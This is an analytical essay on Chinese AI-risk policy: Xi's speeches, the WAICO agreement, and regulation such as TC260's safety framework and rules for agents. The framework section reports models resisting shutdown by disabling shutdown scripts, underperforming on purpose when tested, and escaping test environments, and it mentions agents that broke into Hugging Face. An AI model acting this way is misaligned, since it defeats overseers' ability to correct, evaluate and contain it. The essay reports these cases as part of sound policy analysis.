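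Wagner and Zhou doubted that Xi's words made regulators do anything they were not already doing, because the agencies that write technical standards already had detailed plans. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a cybersecurity standards committee had published a draft plan in January that included future standards on loss of control. In March a committee under the industry ministry proposed to finish its own set within two or three years. Rules that appeared after April would therefore seem to confirm Singer's prediction even if the session had caused none of them. Xi's support might still have helped officials defend their plans against colleagues who put growth first.

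### Did the scientists behind CnAISDA influence Xi?

Singer and colleagues suggested, mainly on the basis of Xi's April speech, that CnAISDA's experts might be influencing the leadership. A ChinaTalk contributor reached a similar view, finding the speech's passage on risk closer to CnAISDA's Paris proposal than to earlier policy statements.

The Chinese texts give this modest support. The network asked for early warning (*yujing*, 预警) about AI systems that might bring catastrophic or existential risks. Xi used the same word, but about "risks" in general. He did not mention the "thresholds" that ChinaTalk quotes, which are also missing from the Chinese version. Both texts pair AI's opportunities with its "risks and challenges", which is very common in official Chinese.

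Both also want AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. Xi used the words in that order, as he had in 2018, but the network put "controllable" before "reliable". Singer and colleagues published a Chinese excerpt of the network's proposal, which does not include monitoring or emergency response, the other two parts of Xi's system.

All three parts of the risk paragraph could have come from sources other than the Paris proposal. Xi had asked for an early-warning system for technological security in January 2019. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms and in the National Emergency Response Plan, which the government revised in February 2025. Concordia AI reports that the plan lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days after the plan's release, the Politburo held a session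 on public security, where Xi grouped AI with disasters and food safety and called for prevention. Ten days before the April session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay in which he called for stronger risk assessment of new technologies and used the same three adjectives.

Singer's other evidence was the phrase "global public good", which he traced to a 2024 statement that Chinese and Western scientists had signed in Venice. ChinaTalk's contributor noticed two problems. Xi said "international" (*guoji*, 国际), which Xinhua's English service changed to "global". More importantly, the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because every country gains when one country prevents a disaster, while Xi was talking about AI itself and the benefits of spreading it. Xi had used the same Chinese term for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme,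 in his report to the 2022 party congress, and that seems a more likely origin than the Venice statement.

Xue Lan is the best candidate for a real connection. He introduced CnAISDA in Paris and had chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms. He is also an expert on emergency management and has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. If one of the scientists suggested treating AI as a possible emergency, it was most likely Xue, who had access to the leadership long before the network existed. Singer and colleagues may therefore be right about the people involved, even if the network was not the channel. Nobody has published evidence that Xue advised on the April speech.

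### What Ding Xuexiang, Li Qiang and Xi told foreigners

Three months before the session, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave a sharper warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the party commission for science and technology, so he has more authority over AI research than any diplomat. Concordia AI reports that he described unchecked international competition in AI as a "gray rhino", a danger that is obvious but ignored. Top officials seldom apply the term to a specific risk, and when they applied it to financial risks, the government tended to act. Ding also promised that China would not engage in "reckless international competition".

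Ding's best-known remark compared AI to driving on a motorway, where nobody dares to accelerate without working brakes. His point was that brakes let a driver go faster, though some listeners will have heard a plea for caution. The remark was a more memorable version of the party's usual formula of development and security, and Xi would have had no reason to disagree with it.

Xi did sound different on competition when he addressed the Politburo in April. He said China had to "take the lead and gain an advantage" in AI and did not mention the dangers of the race, which foreign audiences were warned about. The two messages are compatible if China considers its own efforts orderly and America's reckless. Still, the difference fits the view that Chinese warnings about AI partly serve diplomacy.

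Premier Li Qiang spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. Singer and colleagues had earlier named the conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, judged by how seriously leaders discussed the most advanced AI and whether concrete commitments followed. Li acknowledged that the risks were causing wide concern and said that people still had to agree on how to balance development with security. His main proposal was a world AI cooperation organisation, which China established in Shanghai a year later. The proposal was a significant diplomatic offer, but it placed no limit on any Chinese model, so CnAISDA did not do well on this test.

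Xi put the same proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea on 1 November, and said that AI should benefit people in all countries. He and Li were both expanding on the last paragraph of the April readout, which covered common rules and help for poorer countries. Neither added much to the readout's paragraph on risk. Of the three leaders, only Ding told a foreign audience something about danger that Xi did not tell the Politburo, and he spoke before the session.

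### How much can 96 characters show?

The shortness of the risk paragraph is weak evidence that it means little, because readouts cover every subject in a few lines. It is two sentences long and ends with an old slogan, and Xi named no danger, agency or deadline in it. But the paragraph on self-reliance is only 16 characters longer and also lacks an agency or deadline, and nobody concludes from this that Xi is indifferent to chips.

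The difference in detail is better evidence of Xi's emphasis. He named the technologies that China lacked and the policies that would support them. On risk, he said what kind of system to build but not what it should guard against. Officials seem to have understood this emphasis. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes provincial leaders scrambling to show that they shared Xi's priorities, which it summarizes as homegrown technology and calls "not-so-new".

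The session still raised the standing of AI risk. In 2018 it had been an afterthought to a paragraph on public services, but by 2025 managing it was one of the main tasks Xi set, with new instructions attached. The party's 2024 study guide had told officials to give up growth that came at the expense of safety, but the April readout contains no such trade-off. Xi apparently wanted both faster development and better protection, and he left officials to work out what to do when the two conflicted.

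## Xi's 2026 warnings about loss of control

In 2026 Xi began to speak of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控), a word that appears in none of his earlier known remarks on AI. He used it at a Politburo session in January, although the party did not publish that passage until June. He then used it in public on 17 July, in his keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In the days before the keynote he spoke to a national science conference, and the party's theory journal *Qiushi* ran an essay on people and machines that gives some idea of what "control" may mean to the party. These are the main phrases on risk and control:

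| Text | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo speech, 30 January (readout) | 防范相关风险 | "Guard against related risks" |
| The same speech (full text, 1 June) | 前瞻应对技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用等新型风险 | Prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology getting out of control, lapses in ethics and misuse of data |
| Science conference, 8 July | "双刃剑"效应日益显现; 安全可控 | A "double-edged sword" effect that is "increasingly evident"; "safe and controllable" |
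| *Qiushi* essay, 15 July | 人的主体性消解; 让技术永远成为人的工具 | "The dissolution of human subjectivity"; "letting technology forever remain a tool of humans" |
| WAIC keynote, 17 July | 内生和衍生风险; 始终处于人类控制之下; 防范失控 | "Inherent and secondary risks"; "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" |

### The January speech and its readout

The Politburo's study session of 30 January was about "future industries", meaning technologies that are not yet large businesses. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, gave the briefing. CAICT warned the government about AI arms races in 2018 and later joined CnAISDA, so Yu probably knew the arguments about AI risk well. His briefing is unpublished, so it is not known whether he presented them to the Politburo.

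The readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), covers risk in one clause, an instruction to officials to "guard against related risks". It gave readers in January no sign that Xi had anything new to say about danger.

*Qiushi* published the full speech on 1 June, as Xinhua had announced the day before. In the Chinese text, Xi calls for a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The first risk he lists for it to prepare for is "technology out of control" (技术失控).

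The readout left out other blunt remarks. In the speech, translated into English as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), Xi admitted that China had "no shortage of shortcomings and weak spots". He called for "extraordinary measures" to develop key technologies that China lacked, and warned local governments against "burning money" on fashionable projects. The readout was therefore probably softened throughout, rather than edited to hide a particular fear about AI.

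It is unclear which technology Xi thought might get out of control. The speech lists quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, robots and other machines run by AI, and sixth-generation mobile networks. His warning could apply to an engineered microbe as well as to a robot. But Xi had asked for the same system of monitoring, warning and response at the April 2025 session on AI. His drafters seem to have applied a formula written for AI to new technology in general, so AI was probably one of the technologies they had in mind.

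Party editors may also have revised the speech in the four months before it appeared, so the word could date from the spring. Outsiders have no way to check whether they did.

### The science conference and the *Qiushi* essay

On 8 July Xi addressed the country's scientists at a joint meeting of the national science awards, the two national academies and the China Association for Science and Technology. He said that AI and other frontier technologies were spreading faster and that their "double-edged sword" effect was increasingly evident. In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), Trivium China found the speech upbeat overall but thought Xi's tone on AI had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

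In 2018 Xi spoke only of "potential" risks, which supports Trivium's reading. But the double-edged sword metaphor covers benefits as well as harms, and Xi may have meant that both were becoming clearer. The metaphor is also common, and Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the April 2025 session, had used it about AI before Xi did.

A week later *Qiushi* posted an essay whose title translates as "Let technology forever be a tool of humans". It ends by quoting Xi's speech to the scientists. The byline, Wen Ping, is a pen name used for commentaries, so the essay is closer to an editorial than to one scholar's opinion.

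Wen Ping worries more about what people might give up to machines than about what machines might do to them. People might accept whatever an algorithm produces instead of judging for themselves, or lose the ability to tell real images from false ones. Their work might be reduced to labelling data for computers. The essay's "deeper danger" is that AI could decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can't understand or challenge its decisions.

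The argument comes from Marx, for whom machines extend human abilities and should not be "alienated into a force that dominates humans". The State Council's 2017 plan mentioned "robot alienation" without explaining it, and the essay shows what a party writer can mean by the term. On this account, people can lose control of AI by handing over too many decisions, even if every system works as its makers intended.

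Wen Ping proposes new laws, ethics reviews of AI from research through to use, clearer responsibilities for companies and better public understanding of the technology. The essay does not use the word *shikong*, and it does not discuss systems that deceive their operators or resist being switched off.

### The keynote of 17 July

Xi had never before appeared in person at WAIC, which began in 2018, according to *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). He spoke shortly after President Trump accused China in a prime-time broadcast of stealing American election data on a vast scale. The full text of the keynote is public, but outsiders have only summaries of what Xi told the two Politburo sessions on AI.

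Near the start, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, put four questions that he said people now had to answer:

- "How to get along with thinking machines?"
- How can people stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions?
- How can governance keep up when technology challenges ethics?
- How can everyone benefit when the gap between those with AI and those without it keeps widening?

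His own proposals also had four points. On growth, he called AI a new engine of the world economy and encouraged open source. On risk, he asked countries to keep AI secure and controllable. On culture, he said AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations. On global governance, he wanted a larger role for the United Nations and more help for the Global South, to avoid "new historical injustice".

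The point on risk is 140 Chinese characters long without punctuation, slightly more than the 132 on growth. At the April 2025 session, the paragraph on risk was the shortest and came fifth out of six. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's forum on the keynote, noted the more prominent position and said safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' speeches. However, over a quarter of Xi's point on risk is a complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. This complaint was plainly aimed at American export controls and is unrelated to the safety of AI systems.

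In the rest of the point, Xi again asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and repeated from his 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that AI must always be under human control. He added that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", a phrase close to the title of the *Qiushi* essay.

#### Inherent and secondary risks

Xi also asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*, 内生和衍生风险). *Neisheng* means arising from within, so an inherent risk comes from the system itself, such as a flaw that makes a model behave unpredictably. *Yansheng* means derived, so a secondary risk is a consequence of using AI, such as unemployment. "Secondary" is a slightly misleading translation because it can suggest that these risks matter less.

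Xi did not define either term or give examples. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies took "inherent", the most technical word in the passage, as one cue that he might be concerned about safety flaws in the design of models. An inherent risk comes from within the system, so the term cannot refer only to misuse, as older phrases such as "potential risks" could.

#### The sentence on loss of control

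The word *shikong* (loss of control) appears in the closing paragraphs, outside the four points. The official English version says that, with AI advancing at a staggering speed, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

The Chinese wording is a little stronger, because it says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve such measures. The same sentence says that countries must also judge precisely how much to regulate, which a company could take as a promise that the state will not regulate too much.

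Xi did not say what would be out of control. He was speaking about AI, but *shikong* is also an ordinary word for a situation that gets out of hand. He could have meant a system that ignores its operators, or a technology that spreads faster than governments can manage. The official translators chose "loss of control", the standard term among Western AI safety specialists.

### Was this Xi's first mention of it?

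Arcesati called the keynote Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, which is correct on the published record. His January warning was about technology in general, and his earlier statements on AI used related words such as "controllable" and "human control", but not *shikong*.

Her claim covers only known warnings, however. The January readout replaced a list of specific risks with the phrase "related risks", and readers found out only because *Qiushi* later printed the speech. The readouts of 2018 and April 2025 could have omitted a similar passage. The public record therefore shows that Xi first published a warning about AI and loss of control in July 2026, but not when he first thought of it or mentioned it to colleagues.

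The term was also familiar to Chinese officials, since a cybersecurity committee was planning standards on loss of control a year before Xi's Politburo speech. Xi was again endorsing other people's language, but officials who want to spend money on preventing loss of control can now quote him.

### Why did Xi start saying it?

#### Worry about unpredictable systems

The simplest explanation is that Xi and his advisers had become more worried about AI behaving in ways nobody intended. Arcesati thought Xi's choice of words could indicate this, but she found it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

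The January speech is the best evidence that Xi was really worried. He was addressing the Politburo behind closed doors, with no foreign audience to impress, and the party left the passage out of its public summary. The evidence is weaker than it could be because the speech was not only about AI and outsiders can't be sure that nobody edited it.

Some coverage in the party press also supports this explanation. People's Daily (2026) interviewed the academic Zhu Konglin about Xi's question on thinking machines. Zhu said AI was changing from a tool that follows instructions into a machine that makes decisions, and that people could not fully foresee what it would produce. But he spoke mostly about people's fear of being replaced and the need to settle who is responsible for what.

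#### A wider idea of human control

Arcesati also suggested that the party was moving towards a broader meaning of control, which includes people's judgment and their power over their own lives. The *Qiushi* essay and Xi's question about getting along with machines both fit this suggestion well. People's Daily illustrated his question about ethics with the example of students who let AI write their homework. The reporter compared thinking to a muscle that grows only with use.

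A government worried about disobedient AI systems would fund technical safety research and test models before release, while one worried about human dependence on AI would regulate schools, recommendation algorithms and chatbots, as Chinese agencies already do. Foreign readers could therefore take Xi's words about loss of control as a concession when Chinese officials took them as a reason to continue existing policy.

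Xi may have intended both meanings. But *Qiushi* and *People's Daily* wrote much more about human judgment than about technical controls failing, and most officials will have learned from such articles how to interpret the keynote.

#### Credibility near the frontier

Lu attributed the change to China's technical progress. When Chinese models were well behind, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that their models are approaching the frontier, she argued, they recognise that a credible leader must engage with concerns other countries share. She mentioned the more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state who asked the UN in 2025 for binding limits on AI. Foreign customers may share such concerns, so a reputation for safety could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

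Progress could also have made China's leaders more worried about AI, apart from any concern for their reputation, because a country with more capable models has more reason to fear them. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic, and whether action would follow.

The wish for credibility can explain why Xi warned about loss of control in Shanghai, but not why he had already done so in a closed meeting in January. It also fits poorly with how state media presented the keynote. *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), Xinhua's summary for foreign readers, kept the line on human control but omitted the mentions of "inherent and secondary" risks and loss of control. If the warning had been mainly for foreigners, Xinhua would probably have given it more prominence.

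#### Winning over developing countries

Much of the keynote was an offer to poorer countries. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and cooperation centres with six groupings of states, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He also promised to bring a Chinese AI weather-warning system into use in 30 countries. Observers can check the numbers in these political pledges in 2031, but Xi gave no number, deadline or responsible agency when he spoke about risk.

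Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought such offers carry more weight in countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world, than among sceptics in Washington. She doubted that Beijing would honour its language about diversity when its own politics were at stake. She cited Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese models, a project Beijing is unlikely to support.

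This motive explains which subjects Xi chose and how much time he spent on capacity building. It explains the sentence on loss of control less well, because governments that want access to AI have little use for a warning that it may escape control. The warning may have made China look like a responsible supplier, but the phrase "secure and controllable" would have been enough for that.

Xi therefore most likely began using the term in his speeches because of concern within the leadership, and most likely repeated it in Shanghai for diplomatic reasons. It is still unclear how deep the concern goes, since he has not described the danger or said what China would give up to avoid it.

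### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The conference's main institutional result was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi announced its establishment the next day and called it a milestone in the history of AI.

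In June, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the government had said all parties were welcome to join. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reported that 102 countries and international organizations sent official representatives to the conference. Most of these delegations therefore did not sign.

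WAICO's founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but no wealthy democracies. Even so, UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence helped Beijing present WAICO as a supplement to the UN rather than a rival.

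#### What the agreement requires

The law professor Magliveras (2026) reviews the agreement article by article. WAICO's aims are to make AI available to everyone, create a fair environment for developing it and narrow the gap between countries that have it and those that do not. It also aims to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts" and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, aligning rules and technical standards, and building an open-source ecosystem.

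None of the provisions he describes requires a member to test a model, report an accident, restrict a dangerous system or admit an inspector. WAICO's purposes mention risks in general, but not catastrophe or loss of control. It deals only with civilian AI, which excludes weapons. Members' clearest duty is to pay their annual contributions, and they can leave with a year's notice.

WAICO could still adopt stricter rules later. Magliveras thinks it might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find them hard to ignore. WAICO's Council would have to approve them, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. China is the only member with companies near the AI frontier, so limits on the most capable models would bind China far more than any other member and are unlikely to pass unless Beijing wants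 them.

The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it. Magliveras warns that with three members, WAICO could take decisions with a single vote in favour, because two members would make a quorum. The other member present would have to abstain, since one vote out of two is not a two-thirds majority. But he is right that WAICO could begin work with very little support and struggle if other signatories are slow to ratify.

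Private companies can also contribute money if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Chinese AI companies would have an interest in funding a body that brings their products to new customers.

#### Since July

On 31 July, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the agreement with a Chinese assistant foreign minister present, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, counted 37 members in August, including three other newcomers, Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia. Some of the 37 may have signed the agreement but not ratified it. In late August, Magliveras still described the agreement's entry into force as a future event.

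SESEC found that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership and governance. It listed three priorities for the organization: building members' AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. Safety research and the testing of frontier models are not among them.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China wrote in July that she would not believe WAICO was gaining traction until a broader range of countries joined. Eight more countries have joined, but they are largely similar to the founders, and none is a major AI power. WAICO has started reasonably well as a way to spread Chinese technology and standards, but its commitment on catastrophic risk is only a general statement.

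### Open-source models and control

In the keynote, Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (*kaiyuan kaifang, hezuo gongxiang*, 开源开放、合作共享). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model at the time of the conference. DigiChina said the timing seemed coordinated and listed the release among the week's main events.

Schaefer found Xi's support notable because many observers had expected Chinese companies to stop releasing their models openly. Training costs keep rising, and companies can earn more from models they keep to themselves. More capable models are also more dangerous to release. She thought Beijing nevertheless saw a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology while the United States had no cheap, open alternative.

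The policy is hard to reconcile with Xi's warning. Once a company has released a model openly, neither the company nor the state can recall every copy. Monitoring and early warning might still reveal that a released model was dangerous, but the emergency response could not include withdrawing it.

Beijing argues that openness and safety can advance together. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. After the conference, Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, made the argument at greater length in Beijing Review, a state magazine for foreign readers. He wrote that a few countries should not monopolise AI, that open code and shared technology would release its potential, and that governments should manage the dangers by giving development and security equal weight.

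Fu Ying had argued earlier that openness makes faults easier to find. This is a reasonable argument for ordinary software faults, which people can repair once they find them. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because people who discover the problem after release cannot recall the copies. Jiang's main worries were data security, cyber risks and the gap between rich and poor countries, and for those, openness may well be worth the risk.

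Media reports in July suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some open models. Arcesati could not tell whether the discussion came from concern about alignment or from fear that foreigners would acquire Chinese know-how. The details of any restriction should help show which. If officials want to protect know-how, they will keep the best models from foreigners but let Chinese users have them. If they fear loss of control, they will also stop dangerous models from spreading inside China. Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish, which would give companies their first clear indication of when safety comes before openness.

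## What the leaders' words became in Chinese regulation

Chinese officials have written a good deal about catastrophic AI risk since 2024, but hardly any of it binds companies. The binding rules mostly cover content, data, cybersecurity and chatbots' effects on users. The leaders' language has therefore been a fairly good guide to what officials would write, but a poor one to companies' legal obligations.

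### From three calls to duties on companies

In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. In April 2025, Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring and early warning of AI risks, and for an emergency response system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the documents that correspond to these calls. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, wrote two of these documents.

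| Call | Document | Agency | Duty on companies | Binding? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight system (July 2024) | Interim Measures on generative AI, August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Register public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch | Yes | No, mainly content and users' rights |
| Oversight system (July 2024) | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | TC260 | None, only recommended safeguards | No | Yes |
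| Monitoring and early warning (April 2025) | National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Ministries and local governments | None specific to AI | On officials | Not by name |
| Monitoring and early warning (April 2025) | Cybersecurity Law amendments, January 2026 | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration | No new test for AI models | Yes | Not by name |
| Emergency response (April 2025) | Guide for generative AI services, draft December 2024, final September 2025 | TC260 | Prepare plans, monitor services, grade and handle incidents | No | Mostly banned content, data leaks and cyberattacks |
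| Emergency response (April 2025) | Rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, November 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Report incidents | Yes | Only if the harm involves a cybersecurity incident |

Three of the six documents existed, at least in draft, before the call they seem to answer, so the leaders' words cannot have started that work. The strictest duty is also the oldest, and since August 2023 it has required companies to register any chatbot that could influence public opinion and have it assessed before launch. They must show that it upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is adequately reliable. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished these rules. Beijing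 clearly accepted a commercial cost to control AI, but its main aim was to control what chatbots tell people.

A national standard from April 2025 gives criteria for the assessments. It covers 31 risks, grouped under content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. None of these categories is about weapons or loss of control.

The emergency response guide is similarly practical. It sorts incidents into ten categories and ranks them partly by the importance of the services and data affected, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The guide is voluntary, but the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to activate their emergency plans, fix the problem and report it, according to *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*, a briefing by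 the law firm CMS. The rules of November 2025 gave network operators a common reporting procedure.

A company that runs a public chatbot would presumably have to report a theft of users' data, but it is much less clear that it would have to report a model that deceived testers in the company's own laboratory.

### AI in the emergency plan and the Cybersecurity Law

Zhang and colleagues take the National Emergency Response Plan as a sign that the authorities are "seriously considering" catastrophic AI risks, because the plan lists AI safety alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The full text, which Xinhua published, supports this only weakly, since AI safety appears once, at the end of a long monitoring list that also includes traffic conditions and plant pests.

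Another part of the plan defines emergencies, with examples that range from floods to food safety accidents but do not include AI. The plan also does not name an agency to lead the response to an AI accident. But it assigns cybersecurity incidents to the party's cyberspace office, which is the same body as the Cyberspace Administration, so that regulator would probably take charge. Officials also have a general instruction to raise the response level quickly for extreme events of low probability and high risk, which would cover an AI catastrophe along with many other disasters.

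The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect in January 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that the law now covers AI risk monitoring, risk assessment and security oversight, and endorses the use of AI to defend networks. The amendment commits the state to strengthening its supervision. Regulators can cite it when they write stricter rules, but it does not specify what developers must test.

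The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) sets goals for ministries and provinces but puts no direct safety duty on AI companies. Remler (2026) writes in *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI, that the plan ranks AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy, and makes spreading AI through the economy a priority.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers catastrophic AI risk more fully than any other official Chinese document. TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The framework matches risks with safeguards, but companies do not have to follow it.

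In the first version, TC260 did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might first make a sudden "leap", and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found that the 2025 version discussed weapons more fully. TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data. It also suggested "circuit breakers" for AI systems that escape control.

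TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some models have already rewritten or disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down. Others noticed that they were being tested and performed worse on purpose, or broke out of the test environment into real systems elsewhere. The preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction exceed their control. Western AI safety researchers have the same worries, and TC260 describes them far more precisely than Xi has.

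The TC260 document lists catastrophic risks among many others. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, points to its entries on "cognitive warfare", the loss of cultural diversity and information that threatens the state's ideology. TC260 also states that promoting innovation is the first priority. On catastrophic risks, it commits only to studying guidelines that countries might agree on.

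#### Who borrowed from whom

TC260's framework helps explain the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" in Xi's July 2026 keynote, because it uses the same two Chinese terms as headings. Under "inherent" risks it lists both deceptive models and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software. It puts AI's escape from human control under "secondary" risks. An official who knew the framework could therefore have understood Xi's "inherent risks" to include American sanctions.

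Xi probably took the terms from the regulators. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, whom OhmyNews cites, says the secondary risks entered the framework in 2025. TC260 also adopted the principle of preventing loss of control four months before Xi's closed speech in January 2026.

The regulators then borrowed Xi's language. They released the third version 59 days after his keynote and presented it as a search for the right answers to the "four questions of the times", evidently the ones he had asked in Shanghai. They also repeated his request for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. His support probably made it easier for them to write so openly about AI that resists shutdown. They also had good reason to do so that summer, after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the model platform Hugging Face.

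#### Domestic or foreign audience?

The framework has some diplomatic uses. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the first two versions as carrying out Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 also publishes each version in English. The day after the third version came out, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when journalists asked about American warnings of an AI catastrophe, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

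Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded in 2025 that the framework was mainly for Chinese officials and developers. The Cyberspace Administration releases the framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, and TC260 began turning the first version into technical standards within four months. I find their conclusion persuasive, but their example of standards already in force is the labelling of AI-generated content. The advice on weapons and loss of control had not yet become binding.

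### Companion chatbots and AI agents

Binding rules came sooner where AI was already causing problems for ordinary users. Rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, two days before Xi's keynote. *Why China's government worries about AI* (2026), an April article in The Economist, describes what appear to be the same rules. They prohibit systems from encouraging self-harm or emotional dependence, and followed an apparent rise in "AI boyfriends". The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents because of the rules.

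These rules do not reach catastrophic risk, though they do fit the broad idea of human control in that month's *Qiushi* essay.

China began limiting AI agents after OpenClaw, a free agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, became popular. In March 2026 hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed. Some users then lost sensitive data or paid for computing power they had not meant to use. The authorities feared that hackers could take over people's devices, and regulators issued a binding ban on the software in banks and other sensitive sectors to protect data and networks.

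Within weeks the government asked a group of experts to propose safety standards for agents. In May the Cyberspace Administration, the state economic planners and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard reports that developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it, and that users must keep the final decision. Its report mentions no test that agents must pass and no penalty for developers.

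This sequence closely follows Sheehan's "policy funnel", in which a visible problem leads officials to consult experts and then write rules. Xi may also have contributed. In March, *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times article carried by The Star, quoted him telling a recent meeting of party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". But the harm from OpenClaw would have been enough to prompt a policy without him.

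China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects to be the first in the world. It is the best candidate so far for a binding Chinese rule on loss of control. The third version of the framework gives some idea of what the standard might contain. Every agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person would approve dangerous operations, and the operator would cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. OhmyNews compares this to managing employees. These controls are meant for everyday accidents and misuse, but they would also make it harder for a much more capable agent to escape.

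### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The state-backed China AI Industry Alliance organised them. The companies promised to assess models before making them public, to keep testing them afterwards and to deal promptly with any risks they found. The tests were to include "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and checks on whether its behaviour matches human intentions. (Zhipu had already signed an international pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the first Chinese company to do so, according to Sheehan.)

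The companies updated the commitments in July 2025, in a session that CnAISDA convened at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Five more companies signed. The new text asks signatories to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more precise template for companies to copy. It has "yellow lines", which call for extra safeguards, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. Both cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Companies do not have to adopt it.

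Little is known about whether the signatories have kept their promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years.

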